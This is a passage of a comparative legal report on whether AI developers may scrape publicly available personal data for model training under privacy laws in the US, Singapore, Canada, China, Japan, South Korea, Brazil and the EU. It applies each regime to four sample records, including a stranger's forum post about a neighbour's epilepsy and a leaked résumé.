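By June 2026, 22 states had consumer privacy laws, according to *US Privacy Bill Clash Over AI and Data Protection* (2026), from the news agency IANS. These laws typically exclude public data, but the wording of the exclusion varies.

Oregon's law, in force since July 2024, excludes government records, widely distributed media and information that the person made public, according to Hong and colleagues. It has no counterpart to California's audience rule, so what the neighbour told the stranger makes no difference. The post is outside the law only if the forum counts as widely distributed media. Otherwise, the post is sensitive data, for which Oregon requires opt-in consent, and the result is close to India's and far from California's.

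The Oregon law also covers more organisations. It has no revenue test and applies to anyone doing business in the state who handles the data of at least 100,000 Oregonians in a year, a threshold that a large web corpus could easily pass. Since July 2025 it has covered many nonprofits.

Oregon's law treats children's data as a kind of personal data, which does not include public information. Hong and colleagues therefore overstate the law when they write that it requires consent for all children's data regardless of source. The law would not cover a newspaper's report on a twelve-year-old chess champion, but it probably would cover a stranger's forum post about the same child.

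Congress has passed no comprehensive privacy law. The leading proposal is the SECURE Data Act, a Republican bill that would set one national standard and replace the state laws. A House subcommittee held a hearing on it on 3 June 2026. According to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026), supporters promote the bill as an American alternative to European regulation and argued that uniform rules would help small businesses. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, argued that the country was competing with China to innovate, not with Europe to regulate. Democrats and privacy advocates objected that the bill would weaken stronger state laws such as California's. In September the compliance company Captain Compliance counted 49 federal privacy bills in *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026).

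If the SECURE Data Act passed and displaced the state laws, its treatment of public data would determine what labs anywhere in the country may scrape without privacy duties. Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill* reports that the bill's backers call it a commonsense extension of the state laws. A bill on that model would be more likely to make some version of the exclusion for public data national than to abolish it, and the differences between Oregon's and California's rules would disappear.

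### What else restricts scraping

Information outside the privacy laws is still subject to other legal restrictions. The main federal statute on computer access, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, penalises people who access a computer "without authorization". The leading case on how it applies to scraping is *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*. hiQ, an analytics company, scraped public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might leave their jobs. LinkedIn ordered it to stop in 2017, and hiQ sued to be allowed to continue.

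In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sided with hiQ in its dispute with LinkedIn over scraping public profiles. The Supreme Court sent the case back in 2021 after reading the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act narrowly in Van Buren v. United States, and the Ninth Circuit reached the same result in April 2022. It reasoned that visitors probably need no authorisation to access a site that is open to everyone, so scraping such a site probably does not violate the Act. The court was reviewing a preliminary order, so it decided only what was likely, and courts in other regions need not follow it.

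hiQ then lost under contract law. In November 2022 the trial court found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, which prohibited scraping. The case ended the next month with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ. But a contract binds only those who accept it. In January 2024 a federal court in California held that Meta's terms did not stop Bright Data, a scraping company, from collecting public Facebook and Instagram pages while logged out. A crawler that never opens an account is in a similar position.

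Contract claims against a scraper also belong to the website. LinkedIn can sue a scraper or sell it a licence to the same profiles, and a user with no contract with the scraper has little say in either decision.

Regulators can also use consumer protection law, under which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage app that had misled its users about face recognition, and required the company to delete the models it had built from their photos. That case rested on what Everalbum had told its customers, whereas a lab usually hasn't told anything to the people who appear on the pages it scrapes.

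The FTC would more plausibly argue unfairness, which requires a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. People cannot easily avoid scraping, but injury is harder to prove. The FTC would have a much stronger case if a model gave out someone's home address than if it had only learned from their biography.

Biometric statutes are stricter but cover fewer kinds of data. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to obtain a written release before it collects a fingerprint, a voiceprint or a scan of face geometry. It has no general exemption for public sources, and individuals can sue under it. Clearview AI, which built a face-search engine from photos scraped from social media, settled one such suit in 2022 by agreeing not to sell its database to most private companies. The statute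 does not treat a photograph as a biometric identifier, so the legal risk begins when a company extracts a face template from the image. Developers of image and speech models have to watch for this kind of extraction, but labs that train only on text rarely do.

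## Singapore, Canada, China, Japan, South Korea and Brazil: public data with conditions

In India and California, a developer that can show information is public has no further duties under the data protection law. Singapore, Canada, China and Brazil instead make an exception only to the consent requirement, so the law's other rules still apply. Japan does not require consent to collect most personal data, and South Korea relies mainly on a balancing test like the EU's. The countries also differ on which public data qualifies. Singapore's exception covers almost anything the public can access, while Canada's federal law covers only five kinds of source.

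### Singapore's exception

Section 13 of Singapore's *Personal Data Protection Act 2012* forbids an organisation to collect, use or disclose personal data unless the person consents or the law allows it without consent. Section 17, which Parliament rewrote in the *Personal Data Protection (Amendment) Act 2020*, refers to two schedules of exceptions. Part 2 of the First Schedule contains the exception for publicly available data, which covers collection, use and disclosure. A developer may therefore scrape public pages, train on them and publish the corpus without asking the people described.

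Section 2 of Singapore's *Personal Data Protection Act 2012* (Singapore Statutes Online) defines publicly available data as data "generally available to the public". This includes what people can observe by reasonably expected means at a place or event open to the public, such as a face in the crowd at a street festival. The definition does not depend on who published the data, as India's exclusion does, or require that somebody made the data available lawfully, as California's does. A crawler can apply it much more easily than either, because it depends mainly on whether the page was open.

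The regulator, the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), takes "generally available" to mean that any member of the public could obtain the data with few or no restrictions. Under its general guidelines on the Act, an organisation that collected data while it was public may keep using it after the page disappears, a point India's Act leaves open. A lab that downloads an old Common Crawl archive collects the data at the time of download, when the original page may be gone. But the lab could argue that the data is still generally available because the archive is open to everyone.

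### The PDPC's guidance on generative AI

On 20 July 2026 the PDPC (2026) issued guidelines on the use of personal data in generative AI. It had consulted on a draft for a month and received responses from 40 organisations, including Google and Meta, according to Computer Weekly's *Singapore spells out how personal data can be used in GenAI* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and the Act prevails if the two conflict, as the Indian industry body DSCI notes in its *Brief on Proposed Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data* (2026). In *Navigating the Collection and Use of Personal Data in Generative AI Development* (2026), the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia nevertheless expects them to play a key role when the PDPC decides whether an organisation has broken the Act.

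The PDPC's position is that organisations can rely on the exception to scrape pages that anyone can open and develop a model, according to Rahmat Lim's *PDPC issues Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data in Generative AI* (2026). Most of the guidance on scraping concerns pages behind a "digital barrier", meaning a technical or financial measure that meaningfully restricts access, such as a paywall, registration form, password or software that blocks bots.

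A barrier does not by itself stop data from being public. The organisation has to consider what the barrier is for, whether it leaves the data open to the public at large, how many steps it takes to get past and how complex they are, and whether the same data is freely available elsewhere. The June draft gave three examples of data that stays public behind a barrier, listed in Drew Network Asia's *Singapore* (2026):

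- A public agency's register that charges a fee, because any member of the public can still pay for it.
- A news site that offers a few free articles before asking for payment, because the paywall exists to earn money and is not a substantive obstacle.
- A large forum that anyone may join after giving registration details, because registering is not burdensome.

The third example goes furthest. Someone who posts in a members' forum may expect a limited audience, and the people discussed there may not know that the forum exists. The PDPC looks at how hard it is to join, so a forum with a million members and a two-minute sign-up form counts as public, even if its members expect otherwise.

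If someone could reasonably argue that data behind a barrier is not public, an organisation that relies on the exception must record its reasoning in a data protection impact assessment or another document. It must give that record to the PDPC on request. This will rarely apply to crawlers that never log in and that stop at bot blockers, so most of the documentation duty falls on developers who go past barriers.

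The draft also recommended that anyone planning to scrape behind another organisation's barrier should first notify that organisation. The organisation could then allow the scraping, refuse and strengthen its barriers, or take a dispute to the PDPC. The Association for Competitive Technology, a trade group for small developers, objected that contacting every source individually would be too much for a small developer (*Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026)). It proposed instead letting developers satisfy the recommendation by obeying machine-readable signals such as robots.txt.

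ACT also asked whether robots.txt is a digital barrier. Under the draft's definition it probably is not, because it is a request to crawlers and does not block them from reading anything. If so, a blog whose owner uses robots.txt to refuse AI crawlers would still be publicly available under the Act. The site's terms of use may prohibit scraping, but the PDPC treats contracts and the criminal law as separate matters.

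Rahmat Lim advises people and organisations that put personal data online to set up suitable barriers if they do not want it scraped. This is sensible for someone who runs a website, but it does not help people whose details appear on a site they do not control.

### Customers' data and the two other exceptions

The PDPC is much stricter about data an organisation holds about its own users. Unless an exception applies, the organisation needs consent to train on this data, and a general notice about "new product development" is not enough to obtain it. The notice has to mention AI development, the data involved and how people can refuse. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, gave the example of a customer service team that wants to fine-tune a model on recorded calls.

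People who use a lab's chatbot in Singapore can therefore usually refuse to have their conversations used for training, but people who have never dealt with the lab cannot refuse the use of public pages that describe them. The practical reason is that a lab can notify its users but not strangers. The difference is harder to justify on privacy grounds, since a forum post about someone's health can reveal more than a billing query.

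Two of Singapore's exceptions to consent often come up in discussions of AI. The business improvement exception lets an organisation use data it already holds to improve or develop products, or to learn about its customers' behaviour. The organisation must not be able to reasonably achieve its purpose without data that identifies people, and a reasonable person must consider the use appropriate. The research exception has the same condition about identifiable data, and the research must also have a clear public benefit. The organisation may not use the results to make decisions that affect the individual, or publish anything that identifies people.

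PDPC's *Advisory Guidelines on use of Personal Data in AI Recommendation and Decision* (2024) discussed both exceptions, but only for systems that make recommendations or decisions. Those guidelines do not cover generative AI, as Data Protection Report's *Singapore releases new guidelines on the use of personal data in AI* (2024) notes. The 2026 guidelines mention both as possible exceptions for user data.

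Neither exception authorises web scraping, because both mainly concern the use of data that an organisation has already collected properly. A lab does not need them for public pages, and for other pages its most realistic option is a separate legitimate interests exception in Part 3 of the First Schedule. To use it, the lab must assess the likely harm to individuals, reduce it, show that its interests outweigh the remaining harm, and disclose that it is relying on the exception.

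### The duties that remain

The first condition is reasonable purpose. Under section 18, an organisation may use personal data only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate in the circumstances. Drew Network Asia notes that this condition still applies under the exception for public data. The PDPC evidently accepts ordinary model development as a suitable purpose, since the guidelines explain how to do it. A system for finding strangers' home addresses would be harder to defend, even if it used only public pages. Section 18 also requires the organisation to tell people its purposes, but only where section 20 requires notice, and section 20 exempts data collected under an exception.

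Section 24 requires organisations to take reasonable steps to secure personal data, including data they took from open websites. This duty makes more sense for a corpus than for a single page, because a file of millions of addresses is much more useful to a criminal than one address on one site. Once an organisation concludes that a breach of the file is likely to cause significant harm or is large in scale, it must notify the PDPC within three days.

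Section 25 requires an organisation to stop keeping documents that contain personal data, or to remove what links them to individuals, once they no longer serve the purpose of collection and are not needed for legal or business purposes. Labs reuse corpora for later models, so they can usually name such a purpose. The guidelines encourage labs that keep data for this reason to publish a retention policy explaining why, and to review regularly whether they still need the data. Because the section sets no fixed time limit, a developer with a steady series of models could keep a crawl for years.

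The accuracy duty in section 23 applies only if the organisation is likely to use the data for a decision affecting the person or to disclose it to another organisation. It may not cover a lab that keeps its corpus to itself and makes no decisions about the people in it, but it probably covers one that releases the corpus. The PDPC's recommended practices go further and include verifying accuracy at collection, removing duplicates and outliers, and recording where training data came from. Labs can't verify the facts in billions of web pages, but they already remove duplicates for other reasons.

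People can also ask an organisation what data it holds about them and how it has used the data in the past year, and ask it to correct errors. These rights cover data used to develop models. Stephenson Harwood's *Singapore's PDPC issues new advisory guidance on use of personal data* (2026) reports that the PDPC acknowledges how hard it is to find one person in a training set, but does not regard this as a reason to ignore requests. An organisation may refuse access if the burden would be unreasonable or out of proportion to the person's interests, which gives a lab with billions of documents a plausible defence. An organisation that refuses a correction on reasonable grounds must annotate the data with the requested change.

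Singapore's Act gives people no general right to deletion. They can withdraw consent, but this does not help if a lab relied on the exception for public data, which requires no consent. The guidelines partly fill this gap by encouraging organisations that handle access and correction requests to remove personal data, including inaccurate data, from training sets before future runs. Reading this as a general instruction from the PDPC to remove all personal data would leave the exception with little use.

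The PDPC can order an organisation to stop using data it collected unlawfully and to destroy that data. It can also fine an organisation up to S$1 million, or up to 10% of its annual turnover in Singapore if that turnover exceeds S$10 million. A large foreign lab's maximum fine therefore depends on its turnover in Singapore, not worldwide.

### The four records in Singapore

The woman's blog biography is publicly available, so a lab may train on it without her consent. She has more rights than she would in India or California because she can ask for a copy and correct a mistake, but she cannot make the lab stop training on it.

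The director's entry is also public, even if the register charges a fee, and regardless of whether the register is Singaporean or legally required to publish it. Part of the entry may fall outside most of the Act, because section 4(5) excludes "business contact information" from the rules on consent, purpose, access, security and retention. The term covers a person's name, job title, business address and similar details, unless the person provided them solely for personal purposes. This exclusion is narrow, but it probably covers many staff pages and removes more obligations than the Act's consent exception for public data.

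The forum post about the neighbour's epilepsy also counts as public, because the definition does not depend on who wrote it. The Act has no special category for health data, and the stranger who wrote the post has no duties under the Act if he was acting in a personal capacity. The neighbour could ask the lab for access, but she could ask for a correction only if the post were wrong. Her best argument is that a reasonable person would not consider it appropriate to train on such a post, but the PDPC's general acceptance of scraping weakens this argument. She is better protected in India, where a developer has no legal ground for using the post.

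The leaked résumé is the hardest of the four. No barrier protected it, so the PDPC's test for barriers does not apply, and the lab would argue that anyone could open the file. Two of the Act's criminal provisions, on the misuse of data and on the re-identification of people in anonymised data, support the lab. Each refers to data that is publicly available "solely because of" certain unlawful acts, which assumes that an improper disclosure can make data public. The applicant could argue that a file whose address almost nobody knows is not *generally* available. He could add that no reasonable person would want a lab to keep a phone number it found on a forgotten server. The recruiter probably broke the security duty either way.

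### Canada's closed list

Canada's federal private-sector law, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), applies to commercial activity and normally requires consent. It waives consent for information that is publicly available *and* that a regulation specifies. The regulation, SOR/2001-7, dates from December 2000 and lists five sources:

- Names, addresses and numbers in a public telephone directory, if subscribers can refuse to appear.
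- Professional or business directories.
- Registers that a statute creates and that the public has a legal right to consult.
- Records of courts and similar bodies that are available to the public.
- Publications such as magazines, books and newspapers, in print or electronic form, if the individual provided the information.

For directories, registers and court records, the organisation's collection and use must also relate directly to the purpose for which the information appears there. A company register, for example, exists so that people can find out who is responsible for a company. Checking who runs a company before signing a contract with it therefore meets the condition, but training a chatbot on the register seems unlikely to.

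The list predates social media, so the main dispute is whether "publication" covers it. Clearview AI, a face-search firm, had collected more than three billion images and offered searches of them to police forces and others. The federal privacy commissioner and the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta investigated the firm together and reported in February 2021. Clearview argued that it needed no consent because the images were publicly available.

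The regulators rejected the argument. They held that exceptions to a law protecting a fundamental right should be read narrowly, and that social media pages differ from the listed sources, partly because users keep changing them and controlling who sees them. If "publication" covered everything on the open web, the rest of the list would have little purpose. They also found that Clearview failed a separate requirement to act only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. In their view, the firm was conducting mass surveillance for commercial gain, so even consent could not have made its purpose acceptable.

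The finding on purpose depended on what Clearview did with the faces, and a lab training a general language model could fairly say that it is not trying to identify anyone. But the finding on the list applies to any company that scrapes social media for commercial purposes, whatever it builds.

Clearview withdrew from the Canadian market in 2020 but refused to delete the images, and the three provinces ordered it to comply in December 2021. The Supreme Court of British Columbia upheld that province's order in December 2024. In May 2025 Justice Colin Feasby of Alberta's Court of King's Bench accepted that the commissioner had reasonably interpreted Alberta's law and reasonably found Clearview's purpose improper. But he held that the law's consent requirement, combined with its narrow list of public sources, breached the guarantee of free expression in the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms.

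His main objection was that the rules used to stop Clearview were too broad, because they would also require an ordinary search engine to get consent from everyone whose details appear on the pages it indexes. He struck the words about magazines, books and newspapers from Alberta's regulation, which left "publication" with its ordinary meaning of something intentionally made public.

This ruling concerned Alberta's own list, and the federal list, SOR/2001-7, remains unchanged. The federal list has much the same defect, however, so a lab facing a federal complaint could raise the same constitutional argument. The argument fits language models less well than search engines, because a search engine directs readers to a page that its owner can still edit or remove, while a model may reproduce the content without sending readers there. A court might therefore protect search engines and still let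 the state impose stricter requirements on labs.

In May 2023 the same four regulators announced a joint investigation of OpenAI. They set out to examine whether OpenAI had obtained valid consent for the personal information behind ChatGPT, whether its purposes were appropriate, and whether it had met its duties on openness, access and accuracy. OpenAI's position on purpose is much stronger than Clearview's was. But the regulators' reading of the list in the Clearview case is a serious problem for OpenAI on consent, since ChatGPT's training data included large amounts of web text that no listed source covers. PIPEDA accepts implied consent in some circumstances, so a lab could argue that people who post openly expect others to reuse their words. The regulators rejected implied consent for Clearview's face data, which they considered sensitive, but the argument is more plausible for a blog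 post about gardening.

### The four records in Canada

A blog is closer to a social media page than to a newspaper, so the woman's biography probably falls outside the federal list. If so, a lab would need to argue that she gave implied consent. In Alberta, after Feasby's ruling, the biography counts as a publication because she intentionally made it public, so the lab doesn't need her consent, though it still needs a reasonable purpose.

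The director's entry is in a listed source, but the exception does not apply because training does not relate directly to the register's purpose. PIPEDA's rule for business contact information is much narrower than Singapore's, exempting this information from the privacy rules only when an organisation uses it to communicate with the person about their work. Labs therefore need consent in Canada to train on the director's entry, the most official of the four records, which India, California and Singapore leave largely open to them.

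The federal exception for publications requires that the neighbour provided the information in the forum post herself, and she did not. Alberta's regulation requires that it be reasonable to assume she did, and here it is not. A lab would therefore need her consent, which would normally have to be express because the post concerns her health. The résumé is not in any listed source and nobody intentionally made it public, so a lab cannot use it without consent under either version.

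### China: reasonable scope and a right to refuse

Article 13 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, lists the legal bases for processing. One allows an organisation to process, without consent and within a reasonable scope, personal information that the individual disclosed or that somebody else lawfully disclosed. Under Article 27, the individual may expressly refuse such processing, and the organisation must get consent if the processing would have a major effect on the individual's rights and interests.

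The law does not define "reasonable scope". A narrow reading would limit it to uses that people could foresee when the information became public, which may exclude training on a post written in 2012. A broad reading would allow any use that causes no significant harm. The word "lawfully" is clearer and excludes the leaked résumé. It probably excludes the epilepsy post too, since a stranger generally has no right to publish someone's medical condition. Health information also counts as sensitive, and the law normally requires separate consent to use it.

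Singapore has no equivalent of the right to refuse, but people can use this right only if they know that a lab holds their data. China's rules for AI services make the right slightly easier to use. The Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China, require providers to use lawfully sourced training data and to have consent or another legal basis for any personal information in it.

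Under a 2024 technical document from TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, providers should keep records of what they collect. They should not collect pages whose owners have refused through robots.txt, or personal information whose subjects have refused. A robots.txt file therefore probably carries more weight in China than under Singapore's test for barriers. In 2025 China issued a national standard on the same subject as the TC260 document.

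Regulations on network data security, in force since January 2025, also address crawlers directly. If automated collection unavoidably picks up personal information that is unnecessary or was collected without legally required consent, the organisation must delete or anonymise it. Where this is technically difficult, it may only store and secure the data. As worded, the rule requires a filtering step between crawling and training, because a general crawl is bound to collect such information.

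### Japan: consent for sensitive data

Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information does not require consent to collect ordinary personal data, public or not. An organisation must specify its purpose, announce it or notify people of it, and collect the data by proper means. A lab can therefore scrape a person's biography after publishing a notice of its purpose.

In Japan, an organisation needs consent before collecting sensitive data, such as a person's race, beliefs, medical history or criminal record. One exception covers sensitive data already published by certain parties, including the person herself, government bodies, news organisations and academic institutions. A lab may therefore collect information about a woman's epilepsy without her consent if she wrote about it on her own blog or a newspaper reported it, but not if a stranger posted it on a forum. India's test also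 depends on who published the data, but Japan's applies only to the sensitive part of a crawl.

In June 2023 Japan's regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, warned OpenAI about collecting sensitive data such as medical histories, which a crawler cannot detect before it downloads a page. The commission told the company to try to avoid collecting such data, to reduce what it had collected as soon as possible afterwards, and to delete or de-identify any it still found before turning the text into a training dataset. It also told OpenAI to respect requests not to collect sensitive data from particular sites, unless it had a good reason to refuse, and to explain its purposes in Japanese.

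The warning was administrative guidance and carried no fine. Read literally, the Act forbids collecting a stranger's post about epilepsy, but the commission asked for reasonable efforts to avoid such data and a clean-up before training. That approach is workable, though it leaves a lab unsure how much sensitive data it is allowed to miss.

The commission's reform outline of January 2026, part of its regular review of the Act, would remove the consent requirement for collecting published sensitive data if the organisation publishes certain details and uses the data only to produce statistics, a category that the commission treats as including some AI development. The Act's last two major reforms each took more than eighteen months to come into force after they passed, so labs that scrape in 2026 still have to follow the existing rule. Japan's broad copyright exception for data analysis does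 not affect the consent requirement.

### South Korea: a balancing test with detailed guidance

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act has no general exception for public data. In 2016 the Supreme Court ruled in a case about a company that had sold access to a law professor's published professional details. It held that an organisation needs no separate consent to process data that a person has made public, as long as the processing stays within what that person can objectively be taken to have agreed to. The ruling helps directories more than AI labs, since few people who published something before 2020 can be taken to have agreed to model training.

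The Personal Information Protection Commission therefore directed labs to another basis, legitimate interests, and in July 2024 it published guidance on how developers can rely on it when using public data for AI. The test has the same three parts as the GDPR's, but it is stricter on paper because the Act requires the developer's interest to "clearly" outweigh people's rights.

The commission's guidance turns a vague legal test into something close to a checklist. To help developers pass the test, it suggests checking the sources of training data, removing identifiers, filtering outputs, assessing privacy risks and describing the collection in a public privacy policy. Developers need not adopt every measure and may choose a combination that suits their circumstances.

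A developer relying on legitimate interests still generally needs separate consent or a specific law to process sensitive data, and can process resident registration numbers, which are national identity numbers, only under particular legal provisions. In March 2024 the commission reported on its inspection of several AI providers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Korean company Naver. It found that public data used for training could contain registration, passport and credit card numbers, and recommended stronger measures to remove them. It also planned to give providers the addresses of pages where the authorities had found such numbers exposed. Developers can then drop those pages before training, which makes this one of the more practical forms of help a regulator has offered.

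### Brazil: data manifestly made public

Article 7 of Brazil's General Data Protection Law waives the consent requirement for data that a person has "manifestly made public", but preserves that person's rights and the law's principles. The waiver covers the blog biography but not the neighbour's epilepsy or the leaked résumé, because neither person published the information. A separate paragraph covers publicly accessible data more generally, such as the director's entry, and requires anyone who processes it to consider the purpose, good faith and public interest that justified making it available.

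Parliament relaxed this in 2019. Organisations may process both kinds of data for new purposes if those purposes are legitimate and specific and the person's rights remain protected. Training can therefore be lawful even if nobody had it in mind when the data became public. Lawyers disagree about whether the waiver is itself a legal basis or whether the organisation still needs another, such as legitimate interests. Identifying another basis is safer. The law's duties of transparency, security and access apply in either case.

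In Brazil, when personal data was published by someone other than the person it describes, a lab can usually argue legitimate interests as its legal basis. It can't do so for sensitive data, which has a separate list of legal bases that leaves out legitimate interests. Brazil's data protection authority has acted on AI training, most visibly in 2024, when it temporarily stopped Meta from training on its users' posts.

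### How much a general web crawl would have to change

The table ranks the six countries, from most to least, by how much a developer would have to change a crawl that never logs in, obeys robots.txt and keeps every kind of page.

| Rank | Country | What the developer would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Canada | Get consent for, or remove, almost all information about people that is not in a listed source |
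| 2 | China | Remove unlawfully disclosed and most sensitive data, honour refusals, and keep collection records |
| 3 | Brazil | Separate what people published themselves from the rest, and find a legal basis for the rest |
| 4 | South Korea | Document a balancing test and remove identity numbers and sensitive data |
| 5 | Japan | Publish a notice and remove sensitive data that strangers or unlisted sites published |
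| 6 | Singapore | Very little before training, apart from security and a defensible purpose |

Canada ranks first by a wide margin on the text of its federal law, although it would rank several places lower for a lab operating only in Alberta after Feasby's ruling. The federal wording also overstates the practical burden if regulators accept implied consent for ordinary posts. China ranks second because it combines limits on the data with specific instructions for crawlers and providers. A company that must satisfy Chinese regulators before launching a public chatbot has a stronger reason to follow those instructions than one that might face a complaint years later.

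The order of Brazil and South Korea is the least certain. Both would let a lab argue legitimate interests for most ordinary data, but not for sensitive data. South Korea asks for more safeguards, but its regulator has explained which ones it considers useful. Brazil offers less guidance, and what a lab may do there can depend on who published each fact, which a crawl does not record.

Japan and Singapore would allow nearly the whole crawl. They differ mainly on posts like the one about a neighbour's epilepsy. A lab following the Japanese commission's warning to OpenAI would look for such posts and remove them before training, whereas in Singapore it could keep them unless the PDPC decided that a reasonable person would object.

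## European Union and United Kingdom: no exemption, a balancing test instead

The GDPR has no exemption for public data, and its definition of personal data applies whether or not someone has already published the information. Its exclusions cover activities such as police work and purely personal or household activity.

Two provisions of the GDPR would be unnecessary if it didn't cover public data. Article 14 requires a controller that got personal data from somewhere other than the person concerned to disclose the source and whether it was public. Article 9 bans most uses of special category data but exempts data that the person has "manifestly made public".

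The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rejected a general exemption for published personal data before the GDPR existed. In 2008 it ruled on a Finnish company that collected people's incomes from public tax records, printed them in a newspaper and sold them by text message. It held that such an exemption would largely deprive the data protection rules of their effect. In *Google Spain* (2014), it held that a search engine processes personal data even if it only indexes pages that others have published.

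A lab that crawls the web in the EU therefore has much the same duties to the people whose data appears on the pages it collects as to its own customers, including notifying them and answering their requests for access and deletion.

### An untargeted crawl under the legitimate interests test

Suppose a company in Paris wants text for a general-purpose chatbot. Its crawler follows every link, never logs in, obeys robots.txt and keeps everything it downloads. Consent is unworkable at this scale. The GDPR's other legal bases, such as a contract or a legal obligation, rarely fit a private lab's crawl, which leaves legitimate interests. *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests* (2026), guidance from the French regulator CNIL, describes legitimate interests as the basis AI developers will use most often, provided they meet its conditions and have sufficient safeguards.

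Almost every lab will pass the legitimate interest part of the test, because developing a chatbot counts as one. The company must state the interest clearly. When it cannot yet name every use of its model, the EDPB recommends saying whether the aim of development is commercial, scientific or public, and whether the model is for the company's own use. In October 2024 the Court of Justice held, in a case about a Dutch tennis federation that had sold members' details to sponsors, that a commercial interest can be legitimate if it is lawful.

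Necessity is harder to show, because the company has to rule out less intrusive methods. The EDPB thinks narrowing the collection criteria, instead of scraping a wide part of the internet, may be crucial. It also suggests using synthetic data, or pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names.

The company can fairly answer that a chatbot needs broad training data, and the EDPB accepts that data minimisation, the duty to process no more personal data than the purpose requires, does not forbid training on large volumes. The dispute is then about which personal data the model needs. It can learn grammar from a page without the phone number at the bottom, so the company would struggle to defend keeping phone numbers and bank details. Names are easier to defend, because a chatbot is less useful if it cannot tell users who wrote a novel or who governs a country.

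Existing practice weakens any lab's claim that it needs every page. Ai2 drew Olmo 3's training mix from fewer than 4% of the documents it started with, though much of the rest was repetition. The developers of K2-V2 removed personal data from the same archive.

The balancing test weighs the company's interest against those of everyone on the scraped pages. The EDPB gives weight to people's interest in controlling what happens to information they published for another purpose. It also mentions a chilling effect, where people who feel watched may censor themselves, especially if they post under a pseudonym and a model connected to web search could help someone identify them. Location data, financial data and data about children weigh more heavily than a job title, and indiscriminate large-scale collection also adds weight. The company may consider how likely each harm is, and technical measures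 can reduce that likelihood.

People's reasonable expectations matter too. As a rule of thumb, the EDPB considers that people who make their own data visible to everyone are more likely to expect others to process it. In one of its examples, users can reasonably expect scraping because the platform is freely accessible, does not ban scraping and tells them that it may happen. In another, users cannot reasonably expect it because the platform blocks scrapers with robots.txt and CAPTCHAs and states that it does not allow AI training on their data.

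Both examples concern people who upload their own data. Someone described by another person on the same platform has seen neither the notice nor the ban, so a warning to users is little evidence of what that person expects. The EDPB accepts that many people know companies scrape the web, but not that they therefore expect scraping for every purpose and every type of data.

### The safeguards that can change the result

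If the balance goes against the company, it can add safeguards and weigh the interests again. The EDPB recommends or requires measures at several stages:

- Before the crawl, set precise collection criteria and work out what personal data the sources are likely to hold. Leave out sites that refuse scraping through robots.txt or a CAPTCHA, and sites that structurally contain sensitive information or are mainly for minors.
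- During and after the crawl, use pattern matching to remove social security numbers, phone numbers and other data with a recognisable format. Delete or anonymise unnecessary personal data as soon as possible.
- Before training, remove duplicates and take other steps against memorisation.
- Throughout, publish an up-to-date list of scraped sites and keep an opt-out list that people can join before collection starts.

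Only measures that go beyond a company's existing legal duties are supposed to count in the balancing test. The EDPB does not apply this distinction consistently, since it treats leaving out certain sources both as part of data minimisation, which is already a legal duty, and as a mitigating measure. A company that wants a filter to count would benefit from explaining why the law did not already require it.

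Two more examples show how safeguards affect the outcome. A company that collects public voice recordings to build a voice generator, with no extra measures to protect the data or limit misuse, cannot rely on legitimate interests. A company that builds a text generator can generally pass the balancing test if it uses only freely accessible content that the people concerned manifestly made public. It must also respect copyright opt-outs, limit memorisation, restrict harmful outputs, help people exercise their rights and name its sources in a public privacy policy.

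The Paris company does not fit the favourable example, because its crawl includes forums, directories and stray files in which people appear without having published anything. If it keeps everything, it will probably fail the necessity test. If it excludes the riskiest sites, removes identifiers and runs an opt-out list, it has a respectable but not safe case. However, excluding sites in advance means the crawl is no longer untargeted. A developer that downloads Common Crawl's archive cannot choose what is crawled, but it can skip sites when it extracts the text.

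### Telling people about the crawl

Article 14 normally requires a controller that obtains people's data from another source to tell them within a month who holds the data, why, on what legal basis, where it came from and what rights they have. A lab with billions of pages has no practical way to do this.

Controllers do not have to inform people if doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. For the dataset as a whole, they must weigh the effort against the effect on people who are not told, taking into account the number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards. The EDPB warns that controllers should not routinely rely on this exception unless they process data for public-interest archiving, research or statistics.

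Its own examples allow large crawls more leeway than this warning suggests. In one, a developer collects up to twenty years of social media and forum pages, without direct identifiers, that may concern millions of people. Writing to them all would be disproportionate, so a public notice is enough if the developer also takes measures such as excluding pages that identify people directly. In another, a developer that collects two years of discussions from a closed group of 5,000 people, and has their names and email addresses, must write to each of them.

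The distinction is practical, since only the second developer can reach everyone. But it weakens a developer's duty to contact people individually as its dataset grows, so people in the largest datasets are the least likely to hear that they are in them. Excluding pages that identify people directly would partly make up for this. Applying that exclusion to a whole web crawl would remove most news reports and biographies, which few developers of a general chatbot would accept.

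The EDPB says the public notice should describe the crawler and the categories of data, and list the sources as fully as possible. If the list is incomplete, the lab should describe the types of source that are missing and explain why. As good practice, the EDPB recommends a searchable list of domains and web addresses with collection dates. A blogger could look up her own site in such a list, but someone discussed by a stranger on a forum would first have to know which forum.

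Article 11 limits people's rights further. A lab that does not need to identify the people in its corpus does not have to collect extra information to find them. The rights of access, correction and deletion then apply only if a person supplies enough detail to locate their data. Article 11 does not list the right to object among the rights it suspends.

### Health, religion, politics and other special category data

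A controller that relies on legitimate interests to process special category data also needs one of the exceptions in Article 9(2), and a lab's commercial interest is not among them.

The Court of Justice has interpreted the GDPR's ban on processing special category data strictly. In 2022 it held that publishing the name of an official's spouse or partner can count as processing such data, because the name may reveal the official's sexual orientation. In 2023, in a case between Meta and the German competition authority, it held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data in bulk and cannot separate them at the time, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban, unless an exception applies. Read literally, the 2023 ruling makes almost any web crawl unlawful.

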